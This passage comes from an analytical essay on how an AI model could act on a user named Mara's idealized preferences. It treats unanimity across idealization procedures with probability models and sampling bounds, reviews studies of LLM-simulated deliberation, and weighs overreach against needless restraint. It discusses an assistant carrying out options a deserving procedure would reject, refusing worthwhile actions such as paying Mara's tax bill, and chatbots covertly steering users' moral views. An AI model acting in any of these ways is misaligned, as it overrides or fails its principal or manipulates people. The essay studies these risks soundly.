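About 9 of 100 options pass all ten procedures, and about 1 passes all of a hundred. If the procedures were independent, each added one would remove half of the remaining options. Here the tenth removes only one in eleven, because an option that has passed nine procedures probably has a large shared part, which also helps it pass the tenth.

For other correlations, one can fix the shared part first. Given Z, the private parts are independent, and each procedure endorses the option with chance Φ(Z√(r/(1 − r))), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. Averaging over Z gives the chance that all k endorse it,

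E[Φ(Z√(r/(1 − r)))ᵏ].

Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant Probabilities and the Attainment of Maxima on a Vertex*, use this identity, which they credit to Steck, to study random polynomials. For three procedures there is also an explicit formula,

1/8 + 3 arcsin(r)/(4π),

a special case of a result that *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) traces to David in 1953. It follows from the case of two procedures, where both gains are positive with chance b = ¼ + arcsin(r)/(2π). Let c be the chance that all three gains are positive. By symmetry, c is also the chance that all three are negative, so at least one is positive with chance 1 − c. One can also reach that figure by adding the three single chances of ½, subtracting the three overlaps between pairs and adding back the triple overlap. This gives

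1 − c = 3/2 − 3b + c,

and solving for c gives the formula. Of 100 options, three procedures leave 12.5 at r = 0, 25 at r = ½, 35 at r = 0.8 and 50 at r = 1. The formula also covers negative correlations, which a shared part can't produce. At r = −½ it gives zero, because three gains with that correlation always add up to zero and so cannot all be positive.

Pinasco and colleagues prove that when k is large, the chance that all k procedures endorse an option falls roughly as k^(1 − 1/r), apart from factors that grow only with the logarithm of k. Halving the list takes about a fifth more procedures at r = 0.2, twice as many at r = ½, and about sixteen times as many at r = 0.8. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026) derives the same exponent for correlated events in general. The exponent doesn't depend on how likely each event is on its own, but a smaller, slower-growing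 term does, so the exponent alone is a poor guide to how many options ten procedures will leave.

Real procedures probably come in families instead of being equally correlated. Suppose that ten procedures form two families of five, with correlation ½ inside each family and none between them. Each family endorses an option unanimously with chance 1/6, so both do with chance 1/36, which leaves 2.8 of 100 options. For such cases, *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026) takes 2⁻ᵏ as the baseline chance that k procedures are unanimous and relates any increase over 2⁻ᵏ to the quantity 1ᵀR⁻¹1, where R is the correlation matrix and 1 is a column of ones. If this quantity is lower than it would be under independence, the chance of unanimity is higher by an exponential factor. For ten procedures, the quantity is 10 under independence (0.1 of 100 options remain), 3.3 with the two families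 (2.8 remain) and 1.8 when every pair has correlation ½ (9.1 remain).

Correlation does much less to make procedures agree on the single best option. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, a LessWrong essay, gives the example of grip strength and arm strength, which are strongly correlated, yet the person with the strongest arm in its data does not have the strongest grip. In the normal model, if r is below 1, the chance that two procedures have the same favourite tends to zero as the menu grows. The chance that both prefer a given option to the status quo does not depend on the length of the menu, which is a good reason to define endorsement that way.

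### A core that every procedure endorses

These models are easier to compare if each option has its own endorsement rate q, the fraction that endorse it among all the procedures an agent might admit. If the agent draws k of these procedures at random, the chance that they all endorse the option is qᵏ. Under independence, every option has q = ½. At correlation ½, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across options, and the average of qᵏ is again 1/(k + 1). After many procedures, only options with q very close to 1 are left. An option that 90% of procedures endorse has a 35% chance of being endorsed by all of ten random procedures, but less than a 0.003% chance with a hundred.

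In both models, the list eventually shrinks to nothing because no option has q equal to exactly 1. Now suppose that a fraction s of the options does, for structural reasons, and that each of the others survives k procedures with chance cₖ. The expected number of endorsed options is

n[s + (1 − s)cₖ].

As k grows, cₖ falls to zero and the count levels off at s × n. With 100 options, a core of 5%, and independent verdicts on the rest, 8 options are left after five procedures and 5.1 after ten. If the verdicts on the rest have correlation ½, the decline is slower, with 14 options left after ten procedures and 6 after a hundred. Both counts eventually settle at 5, so in the long run it makes no difference whether the agent has admitted a hundred procedures or a thousand. If s were zero instead of 5%, both counts would fall to zero and the agent could not act at all.

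An option might be in the core because it protects something that almost any set of values needs. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Even so, Fred would not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips. He could reach that wish without long reflection, and it would probably survive most ways of reflecting. Paying Mara's tax bill is similar on a smaller scale, since she needs to keep her land whether she wants to farm it, give it away or sell it.

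However, P6 does not endorse paying the bill. The size of the core depends on both the person and the population of procedures the agent draws from. Admitting more procedures of the same kinds does not change s, but admitting one of a new kind can reduce it to zero. The core can also shrink gradually. If each procedure has a 1% chance of rejecting any given core option because of some quirk, about 90% of the core survives ten procedures but only 37% survives a hundred. A count that stays level over the first dozen procedures is therefore weak evidence that it will stay level indefinitely.

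### Undominated options multiply

The set of undominated options grows as the endorsed set shrinks, and we can calculate how fast it grows in a similar way. Suppose each procedure ranks 100 options independently and at random. With one procedure, the only undominated option is the one it ranks first.

With two procedures, line the options up from best to worst in the first procedure's ranking. An option is undominated exactly when the second procedure ranks it above everything ahead of it in the line. For the option in place i, this means being the second procedure's favourite among the first i options, which has chance 1/i. The expected number of undominated options is the sum of these chances,

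H₁₀₀ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2.

*On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* reaches the same sum by counting the records in a random sequence. For three procedures, the general formula in Fill and Sun (2024), *On the Probability of a Pareto Record*, gives ½(H₁₀₀² + 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100²), or about 14.3. *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games* (1981) also assumes random rankings, with bargainers in place of procedures.

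Here are the expected numbers for 100 options under each model.

| Procedures | Endorsed: independent | Endorsed: correlation ½ | Endorsed: 5% core, the rest independent | Undominated: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 25 | 16.9 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 16.7 | 8.0 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 93.8 |

With ten independent procedures, the endorsed set is usually empty and 94 of the 100 options are undominated. An agent that stopped looking for options every procedure endorses, and instead ruled out only those that another option beats, would still get almost no guidance, because it would eliminate only six. Fill and Sun note that the undominated share rises toward 100% as procedures are added.

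The number of undominated options also depends on how the procedures are related. Under Fill and Sun's definitions, positive dependence can lower the expected number to as few as one, and negative dependence can raise it to as many as the whole menu. A trade-off between what two procedures value is enough to raise it. If the options are random ways of spending at most a fixed budget on two goods, and each procedure values a different good, about 17 of 100 options are undominated on average, compared with 5.2 under independence.

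Cristi, Kong and Zhang (2026) find in *The Pareto Secretary Problem* that when k procedures give n options normally distributed scores, the expected number of undominated options grows in proportion to (log n)ᵏ⁻¹. This growth rate holds for any fixed correlations between the procedures, provided no procedure's scores are fully determined by the others'. The correlations change only the multiplier. But if an admissible set contains two procedures that rank the options in exactly opposite orders, every option is undominated, whatever the other procedures favour, and the endorsed set is empty.

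An agent with a large undominated set may still be able to narrow it. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, shows that even crude comparisons between different people's well-being can narrow the undominated outcomes to a relatively small subset. However, such comparisons require information beyond the procedures' rankings, which the agent must get from another source.

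### What makes idealizations agree

In the normal model, r stands for everything that makes one idealized self's approval a sign of another's. Part of r comes from the psychology the selves start with. In the forum post *CEV*, short for Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", Stuart Armstrong observes that human minds are close together compared with the range of possible minds. Two versions of one person should start closer still. How much of that closeness lasts depends on how much a procedure changes the person. Pivato remarks that different therapies for depression may produce slightly different people, with different preferences. P4, which keeps Mara close to her present commitments, may change her no more than such a therapy would, whereas P6 may preserve hardly any of her tastes.

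Learning the same facts can also increase agreement among idealized selves. In Yudkowsky's story of the boxes, a Fred who guesses box A and a Fred who guesses box B stop disagreeing once both learn where the diamond is. This happens when the selves have the same end and differ about the means. If their ends differ, learning a fact can make them disagree. If Mara's barns turned out to shelter rare owls, a version of her who loves wildlife would turn against the holiday lets, while a version who wants a secure income would still favour them.

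An option's specificity also matters. Yudkowsky would require more consensus to steer humanity into a narrow slice of its possible futures than into a broad one, and less consensus to keep it out of a narrow slice. Simple arithmetic supports the first point. Suppose that each detail of a plan independently has a 5% chance of making each procedure reject the plan. With six procedures, the chance that all of them endorse a plan with one detail is 0.95⁶, about 74%, but with five details it is 0.95³⁰, about 21%. "Look after the land" will therefore win wider agreement than a plan that names the fields, the fences and the buyer. But the assistant can't carry out the vague version without filling in the details, and some of the agreement may disappear when it does.

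### Distance and divergence

Armstrong argues that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes". His example is a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian. One can infer very little from their ideologies about how they treat people from day to day, since any of them might be rude or kind. Ideology is a better guide to how they vote, where they donate and what they would do with power. It matters most to how they would redesign the universe, and one person's paradise would nearly always be hell for the others. Extrapolation relies on people's ideals, including their wish to be better people, so he expects it to draw on the kind of thinking where they differ most.

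The example combines two things that could vary separately, the size of the question and the distance of the extrapolation. All four people are ordinary and unidealized, and they disagree more only because the questions get bigger. This supports the idea that agreement is easier to find on small, familiar options such as insulating a house. It is weaker evidence that longer reflection would make people disagree more about a question of fixed size.

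One commenter under Armstrong's post replies that a good extrapolation would mostly do away with detached, large-scale thinking. It would model what a person would want if they expected the same consequences as a well-informed AI, rather than tell a believer that God does not exist and record the angry rebuttal. Abstract ideals would matter only where they affected particular situations the person could live in. Another commenter expects extrapolation to make agreement easier because history shows people cooperating more and more. A third objects that everyday life quickly makes people behave alike, but their values converge far more slowly, if at all. Another comment, written sarcastically in the voice of someone sure that everybody else will agree once their upbringing, neuroses and bad arithmetic are corrected, is a fair warning to anyone who finds it obvious that better information would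 produce consensus.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) also doubt that moral disagreement is temporary, and they worry that AI systems that overlook it will provoke resistance and erode trust. But they are concerned with differences between people, and an assistant that idealizes only Mara faces a different problem.

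A small extension of the normal model brings out the difference. Suppose that the judged gains start with a shared variance A and a private variance B, where variance measures how widely a quantity is spread. Each step of reflection then adds independent changes, with variance a for the shared part and b for the private part. After t steps, the correlation between two procedures is

r = (A + at)/(A + B + (a + b)t).

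The value of r rises with t if the shared part makes up a larger share of the changes than of the starting point, and falls if it makes up a smaller share. Different people disagree at the outset, so B is positive and enough shared learning can bring them together. Idealizations of one person start with the same judgments, so B is zero and r starts at 1. Any lasting private change then lowers r.

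Suppose A is 1 and each step adds a private variance of 0.1 and no shared variance. The correlation falls to ½ after ten steps and to 0.1 after ninety. Three procedures would all endorse 50 of 100 options at the start, 25 after ten steps and 15 after ninety. If each step also adds a shared variance of 0.1, they all endorse 30 options after ten steps, and the number never falls below 25. Both Armstrong and his critics could therefore be right about some kinds of reflection, depending on how much of what people learn moves them in the same direction.

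Differences in what the idealized selves know can disappear over time. If one version of Mara reads a report in January and another reads it in June, they may disagree in March, but the disagreement can end once both have read it. Convictions that depend on the order of learning, like those in Carlsmith's example, may persist. Yudkowsky expects both convergence and divergence. Different possible Freds would probably write different AIs after the years of education needed to write one, but someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

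Armstrong would instead find what people's present wishes have in common first, and only then extrapolate it. For Mara, this would mean settling what she and her nearest idealized selves agree on before working out how further reflection would change it. Her most distant selves then couldn't veto the tax bill at the outset. But there is more than one way to extrapolate even an agreed starting point, so her assistant could face the same disagreement again at the second stage.

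## Estimating how sensitive the endorsed set is

Nobody knows the endorsement rate or the correlation for Mara's idealized selves, so her assistant cannot use the chance models to estimate how fragile its list is. It can use actual verdicts instead, if it can get some. It lists the options, draws a sample of idealization procedures, records which procedures veto which options, and calculates from that record how many options would have remained with smaller samples. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to get verdicts worth counting.

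### Counting vetoes

The assistant has to define the set it is sampling from before it draws a sample. For example, if full information is the only requirement, Mara could read twenty reports in about 2.4 quintillion orders. The assistant can't try them all, but it can try thirty random orders.

Suppose that it has sampled m procedures and that v of them veto a particular option. If we pick j of the m procedures at random, the option survives when none of the j is among the v that veto it. There are C(m, j) ways to choose j procedures from m, and C(m − v, j) of them avoid every veto. The option therefore survives with chance

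C(m − v, j)/C(m, j).

Adding these chances over all options gives the expected size of the endorsed set with j procedures. The results for j = 1, 2, …, m form a *survival curve*. The curve averages over every order of adding the procedures, so it does not depend on which came first.

Here is the calculation for P1 to P5 in Mara's example.

| Option | Vetoes | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 | j = 5 |
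|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: tax bill | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b: insulation | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| c: reserve | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| d: end livestock | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| e: sell and donate | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f: holiday lets | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected number left | | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1 |

Two procedures leave 2.4 options on average, but P2 and P3 together leave four, while P4 and P5 together leave only the tax bill.

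The fall from 1.2 to 1 is the average number of options that the fifth procedure removes, and there is a quicker way to calculate it. The last procedure to enter removes an option only if it alone vetoes that option. In a random order, each procedure has a 1/m chance of coming last, so an option with exactly one veto has a 1/m chance of being removed at the last step. The average loss is therefore the number of options with exactly one veto, divided by m. Only the insulation has exactly one veto here, so the average loss is 1/5 = 0.2.

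The single-veto estimate can also be used to forecast the loss from the next procedure. If every procedure is a random draw from the same population, the average loss gets smaller with each step, so 0.2 should be slightly too high for the sixth procedure. But P6 removes the tax bill, the only option left. The forecast assumes that the next procedure resembles the earlier ones. Unlike P6, none of the first five involves unlimited enhancement, so their verdicts provide very little evidence about the effect of removing the limits.

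Adding P6 to the sample changes the curve to 3.5, 1.9, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This one addition lowers the expected number of options left by four procedures from 1.2 to 0.5. It would be safer for the assistant to divide the procedures into kinds, sample within each kind and compare the curves, though it would still learn nothing about a kind it had not thought of.

### What a sample can certify

The first five procedures all endorse paying the tax bill. Suppose they were random draws from a large population in which a fraction p would veto the payment. The chance of drawing five endorsements would be (1 − p)⁵, which is about 5% when p is 45%. So five endorsements give 95% confidence only that no more than about 45% of the population would veto the payment.

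If all m sampled idealizations endorse an option, the 95% upper limit on the share that would veto it is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is close to 3/m once m is large. Thirty endorsements out of thirty give a limit of about 10%, and 300 out of 300 give a limit of about 1%. The 95% describes the method's reliability. If the true share were above the limit, fewer than one sample in twenty would be unanimous.

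The bound holds for an option that the assistant chose before seeing any verdicts. If it looks through 100 options and picks one with no vetoes, that option may have passed by luck. An option that 10% of procedures would veto has a 4% chance of passing thirty of them, so about four of 100 such options would pass. The assistant can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the n options it examined, which changes the limit from 3/m to about ln(20n)/m. With 100 options, the numerator is 7.6. Thirty unanimous endorsements then support a limit of only about 22% (the approximation gives 25%), and a limit of 1% requires about 760 samples instead of 300. This correction works even if the verdicts on different options are linked.

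Using two samples often takes less work. The assistant can pick a promising option with the first and test only that option on a fresh sample, where the 3/m bound applies.

A sample of this sort cannot establish that every procedure endorses an option. If one procedure in a thousand would veto it, 300 random draws will miss the veto 74% of the time. Sampling can support the claim that nearly all procedures endorse the option, and a single accurate veto is enough to show that not all do. To establish unanimity, the assistant would need to check every member of a finite admissible set, or prove that the unchecked value functions are blends of ones it has checked. An assistant that acts on a sample is in effect using a weaker rule, such as "probably no more than 1% would veto this", and should say so.

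The bound also assumes independent draws and accurate records. Thirty runs of one computer model with slightly different prompts may provide no more information than five independent procedures, which would raise the bound from 10% to 45%.

Recording errors can wrongly remove options from the list or add them to it. If each endorsement has a 2% chance of being recorded as a veto, an option that all of a hundred procedures endorse has only a 13% chance of staying on the list. Asking each procedure three times and taking the majority answer raises that to 89%, provided the errors are independent. Recording a veto as an endorsement is more dangerous, since it lets the agent do something it should not.

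### Which procedure, how far away, and how many

To find which procedure is responsible for a short list, the assistant can compute each procedure's *leave-one-out influence*, the number of options that would come back if the assistant dropped that procedure and kept the rest. Among the first five procedures, P5 has an influence of 1 because it alone vetoes the insulation, and the others have an influence of 0. Adding up the influences and dividing by m gives the single-veto estimate.

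When P6 joins, its influence is 1 because it alone vetoes the tax bill. P5's influence drops to 0 because P6 now vetoes the insulation too. Removing P6 alone would restore only the tax bill, while removing both would also restore the insulation. Similar procedures can hide each other's influence in this way, so the assistant should also try removing whole families.

The distance of the nearest objection matters too. Ben-Haim (2010), an engineer at the Technion in Israel, measures something similar in *info-gap decision theory*, a method for choosing designs when nobody can say how wrong the best estimate is. It starts from the best estimate and surrounds it with ever larger sets of possibilities. A design's robustness is the size of the largest set throughout which it still performs acceptably. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* writes this as

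α(d, û) = max{α ≥ 0 : r(d, u) ≥ r* for every u in U(α, û)},

where d is the decision, û is the best estimate, U(α, û) is the set of possibilities within distance α of it, r is the result and r* is the lowest acceptable result. For idealizations, û is the procedure that the agent finds most credible, and an option stops being acceptable when a procedure vetoes it.

Suppose the assistant puts full information, P1, at the centre, with P2 and P4 at distance 1, P3 at distance 2, P5 at distance 3 and P6 at distance 4. The nearest veto of the tax bill is at distance 4, and the nearest veto of the insulation is at distance 3. The reserve and the holiday lets are both vetoed at distance 1, and P1 vetoes the other two options. The tax bill and the insulation look much safer than the rest, even though the full set of six idealizations endorses none of the options.

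These distances are invented, and nothing in the theory supplies the right ones. The results also depend on the choice of centre. If the assistant started from P6, the tax bill would have no robustness, while ending livestock farming would have some. Ben-Haim accepts that changing the best guess usually changes the decision, but replies that the method does not assume the guess is correct, because it measures how wrong the guess can be before the results become unacceptable. How much robustness is enough remains a value judgment.

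*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) objects that vast regions of the uncertainty space may have no effect on the result. This is a problem for idealizations because an option that one eccentric procedure rejects at distance 1, and a thousand others endorse, gets the same score as an option that every procedure from distance 1 outward rejects. Ben-Haim points out that the sets usually expand without limit, so the analysis isn't confined to the neighbourhood of the guess. But the score still depends only on the distance at which the first failure occurs.

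Counting the procedures on each side avoids that problem. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) explains how *stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* does this for value functions. The analyst samples many value functions that fit what a person has said. The *rank acceptability index* is the share of these functions that put an option in a given place, such as first. The *pairwise winning index* is the share that rank one option above another. When an option is compared with the status quo, its pairwise winning index is the share of procedures that endorse it, and the unanimity rule requires that share to be 100%.

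The earlier scores under P1 and P2 illustrate this. Ending livestock farming scored −3 under P1 and +5 under P2. A value function that weights P1 by w and P2 by 1 − w gives it a score of 5 − 8w, which is positive when w is below 5/8. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, 62.5% of the functions endorse it. Insulation ranks first under 57% of these functions, the reserve under 26% and ending livestock farming under 17%.

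*Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) also defines a *central weight vector*, which describes the typical preferences of someone who ranks a given option first. Someone who ranks the insulation first would typically give P1 a weight of about 0.71.

The shares depend on how the analyst distributes the weights. If larger weights on P1 are proportionally more likely, the share that endorses ending livestock farming falls from 62.5% to 39%. The shares also depend on the units of the scores. Multiplying all of P2's scores by a hundred, which doesn't change the endorsed set, would raise the original 62.5% to over 99%.

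Arcidiacono and colleagues therefore try to infer the distribution from the person's comparisons, including tentative ones such as "I lean towards a over b". They find a reference value function that represents the person's answers and give less probability to functions further from it. This makes the weights less arbitrary, but Mara's present comparisons may be a poor guide to how much weight her idealized selves deserve.

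### Measuring indecision by the price of a change

A veto count treats a mild objection like a violent one. Karni and Vierø offer a way to measure how large a gap is. They define a person's inertia as the range of prices at which the person keeps what they have. In their model of the investor with equal holdings of two securities, that range runs from

p₁/(1 − p₁) to p₂/(1 − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the lowest and highest probabilities that the investor admits for state 1. If the probabilities run from 40% to 60%, the investor stays put at any price ratio from 0.67 to 1.5. If they run from 30% to 70%, the range widens to between 0.43 and 2.33.

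The same measure could work for Mara's land. Suppose P1 values one of her fields at $40,000, P2 at $55,000 and P4 at $70,000. All three would endorse selling it only above $70,000 and, if she did not own it, buying it only below $40,000. The $30,000 gap measures their disagreement about the field. Adding a procedure that values the field at $50,000 does not change the gap, while adding one that values it at $10,000 doubles it. The assistant can also use the gap to see how far an offer falls short of agreement, which a count of vetoes does not show. But the measure works only for things that the idealized selves are willing to price, which may exclude P6 because it may have no use for dollars.

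For actual people, Karni and Vierø describe a way to elicit truthful reports of such ranges. A person faces a bet on an uncertain event and a lottery with the same prizes and a known chance of winning. The person reports a lower and an upper number. The experimenter then draws the lottery's chance of winning at random. The person gets the bet if that chance is at or below the lower number, and the lottery if it is at or above the upper number. If it falls between the two, the person chooses later but pays a small fee. Reporting too wide a range risks unnecessary fees, and reporting too narrow a range risks getting something the person would not have picked. If the fee is small enough, the best strategy is to report the true range.

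Some of this indecision exists before any idealization. Karni and Vierø cite a 2019 experiment by Cettolin and Riedl in which subjects could choose a bet, a lottery or a 50-50 mixture of the two. About half repeatedly chose the mixture but sometimes refused to pay to keep it, which is consistent with incomplete preferences.

More information does not always reduce indecision. In Karni and Vierø's example, an urn contains blue, green and yellow balls. Someone thinks the chance of blue is between 1/3 and 2/3, that of green between 0 and 1/3, and that of yellow between 1/3 and 2/3. On learning there are no yellow balls, this person updates every admissible set of probabilities. The range for blue becomes 1/2 to 1, so its width grows from 1/3 to 1/2.

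### Getting verdicts from simulated reflection

Every measure so far needs a record of what the procedures endorse. Mara can't go through each procedure in turn and report what she wants, because she can't go back to being the person she was before the first one. Asking her can also affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often assemble their preferences while answering, so the wording and order of questions affect what they say they want. An assistant could instead simulate Mara, or study how reflection changes people who resemble her.

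*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a method for simulating one person. It gives a language model that person's past choices between pairs of chatbot replies, sometimes with their later explanations and records of how they used the interface. The model predicts whether the person has any preference in a new case and, if so, which reply they prefer. Separating these steps would be useful here because indifference counts as a veto. But the method predicts the person's present judgments, while an idealization procedure needs to predict what they would think after being idealized.

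Language models can be good at the first task and bad at the second. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from America in One Room, an event in 2019 at which 526 registered voters read balanced briefings and discussed policy. Wali and Tayyab built a simulated persona for each voter from 13 facts such as party, age and income. They put up to 72 questions to the personas before and after a briefing. On five questions about supporters of the opposing party, the actual voters became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the changes in the simulations:

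| Model | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1 reversed the human change, three models exaggerated it five to seven times, and DeepSeek V3 barely moved.

Suppose Mara scores an option at +0.5 compared with the status quo, and real reflection would lower this by 0.2, so she would still endorse it. A model that exaggerated the change as much as Gemini did would lower the score by about 1.3 and record a false veto, which would remove the option from the endorsed set. A model that predicted no change would make every procedure agree with Mara's present view, so the set would look more robust than it is.

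Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess. The personas' hostility then fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, over three times the human change. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. The result also suggests that a simulated change of mind may depend little on the arguments in the briefing. The comparison is imperfect, because the voters had moderated discussions and sessions with experts, while the simulated personas only read. It also covers a single event in one country.

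Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested six models, including the newer GPT-6-sol, by giving 640 simulated Koreans questions from national surveys. Two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose an identical pair of answers 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real respondents. If simulated idealizations of Mara are also too similar to each other, they will produce too few vetoes, and a unanimous sample will be weaker evidence than the 3/m bound suggests.

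Jang and colleagues then had personas debate in groups of six. In five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same views when personas could see only their own earlier remarks as when they could see each other's. So if Mara's assistant simulates P3, which is supposed to involve long argument with others, the result might be no different from a simulated Mara talking to herself.

About half of the personas changed sides during a debate, but far fewer did so when the prompt included a line restating their starting position. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) also reports that simulated agents rarely reversed a position once they had stated it. In one test, the agents discussed whether to save 200 lives for certain or take a one-third chance of saving 600, and the discussion mostly strengthened their initial leanings. So a reminder of Mara's commitments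 could, without the assistant noticing, turn a simulation of P3 into something like P4, which stays close to those commitments.

Jang and colleagues also compared simulations with a real 2017 deliberation in South Korea on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from the records of actual respondents. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after they received information, and 59.2% after three days of discussion. Among the simulated agents, initial support ranged from 29% to 89% across the six models, but with every model a majority ended up favoring a halt to construction. The simulated discussion was much thinner than the real one, and each agent's profile held only five facts about a person. An assistant that had worked for Mara for years would know far more about her, but nobody has yet shown how much that would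 help.

### Evidence from people who reflect with help

Studies of real people avoid the problem of simulation, but someone who has gone through one procedure can't come to another one fresh. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to different procedures and compare the groups.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether the choice of procedure matters. In the study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas and, a week later, discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from overall consequences. The two groups started out alike, but each moved towards its chatbot's outlook. Afterwards, the group with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based inclinations, and the other group scored 0.98 higher on consequence-based ones. Two weeks later, the differences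 were still 0.53 and 0.73.

Two procedures that differed only in the chatbot people talked to led similar people to different moral views, and the difference lasted at least two weeks. "Long argument with others" may therefore cover many different procedures, just as "full information" does. However, Lyu and colleagues built each chatbot to argue from one moral theory, and this experiment had no group without a chatbot. It does not show how far apart two balanced chatbots would lead people.

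Lyu and colleagues take the persistence as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), however, 53 participants discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and others with a neutral one. The directive chatbot changed their judgments, and the effect was stronger two weeks later, although the participants had not noticed any attempt to persuade them and rated both chatbots equally convincing. A lasting change of mind can therefore come from covert steering, so an agent should not admit a procedure just because its effects last.

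Chatbots without such instructions seem to have milder effects. In Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx's *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six language models, most of them about policy proposals from a set of 65. Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes in opinion with those at four earlier deliberative polls, where citizens had read balanced materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats. A control group that talked to a chatbot about travel did not show this pattern. The six models also had similar effects, which is some evidence that different forms of informed reflection can shift people's opinions in the same direction.

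On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of people's views fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats. The rise was not clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). To explain the rise, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

Group averages leave the assistant's main question partly open. Suppose that 60% of people endorse an option after a deliberative poll and 60% of a similar group endorse it after talking to a chatbot. The share who would endorse it under both procedures could be as high as 60%, if each person would reach the same verdict either way, or as low as 20%. Different averages are more informative because they imply that some people would reach different verdicts. If the averages were 60% and 40%, at least 20% of people would.

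An assistant could use studies like these to check its simulations. Wali and Tayyab recommend first running a small deliberative poll, then simulating the same participants with the same briefings, and rejecting a model that moves opinions the wrong way on questions about identity. If the model moves them the right way but too far, the researcher can scale the changes down. These checks would catch some errors about ordinary reflection, but no poll can test simulations of P5 or P6, because nobody has undergone great cognitive enhancement.

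Jang and colleagues consider simulated deliberation more promising for finding arguments than for predicting what people will conclude. An assistant could use simulated idealizations the same way. Thirty simulated endorsements of the insulation would be weak evidence, since all thirty might reflect the same model's biases. But if a simulated Mara objected that the insulation would seal up a wall where swifts nest, the assistant could look for nests and ask the actual Mara whether she minds.

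## What is lost when the set is too wide or too narrow

An agent risks *overreach* if its set of admissible idealization procedures is too narrow, which means it may carry out an option that a wrongly excluded procedure would reject. If the set is too wide, the agent risks *needless restraint*, which means it may give up a real improvement because a wrongly admitted procedure rejects it.

An assistant that admits only P1, full information, will convert Mara's barns into holiday lets. This is overreach if P2, vivid acquaintance with everyone affected, should also be admitted, because P2 rules out the lets. If the assistant admits all six procedures, it will leave the tax bill unpaid, and Mara could lose the farm. That restraint is needless if P6, the self with a brain the size of a galaxy, should have been excluded.

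Yudkowsky gives a reason to fear that an agent staying close to present values will overreach. In 2004 he noted that people who were not very old could remember racially segregated buses, and he asked which common practices of his day would similarly horrify later generations. His candidates include caging chimpanzees and sending children to school. An assistant that admitted only P1 and P4 might build cages for Mara's hens, although a version of her that it had excluded would be appalled. Needless restraint, such as not installing insulation, is harder to notice than overreach because it leaves nothing to see.

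### Putting a price on each error

Suppose the assistant gives P1 a 95% chance of belonging in the admissible set, P2 90%, P3 80%, P4 90%, P5 40% and P6 10%, and treats these chances as independent. Carrying out an option gains 1 if no procedure that belongs in the set rejects it, and loses h if at least one does. Leaving an option alone gains and loses nothing.

Only P6 rejects paying the tax bill, so the payment is acceptable with a chance of 0.9. Both P5 and P6 reject the insulation, which is acceptable only if neither deserves a say, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. P4 rejects the reserve as well, which brings its chance down to 0.054. If an option is acceptable with chance q, carrying it out is worth

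q − h(1 − q)

on average. The table shows what happens as the assistant admits the procedures in numbered order. The "overreach" column gives the expected number of options that it carries out against the verdict of a deserving procedure. The "restraint" column gives the expected number of acceptable options that it leaves undone.

| Procedures admitted | Carried out | Overreach | Restraint | Value at h = 1 | Value at h = 3 | Value at h = 10 |
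|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, f | 2.50 | 0.01 | −0.99 | −5.98 | −23.4 |
| 2 or 3 | a, b, c | 1.51 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −3.02 | −13.6 |
| 4 | a, b | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.88 | −0.24 | −4.2 |
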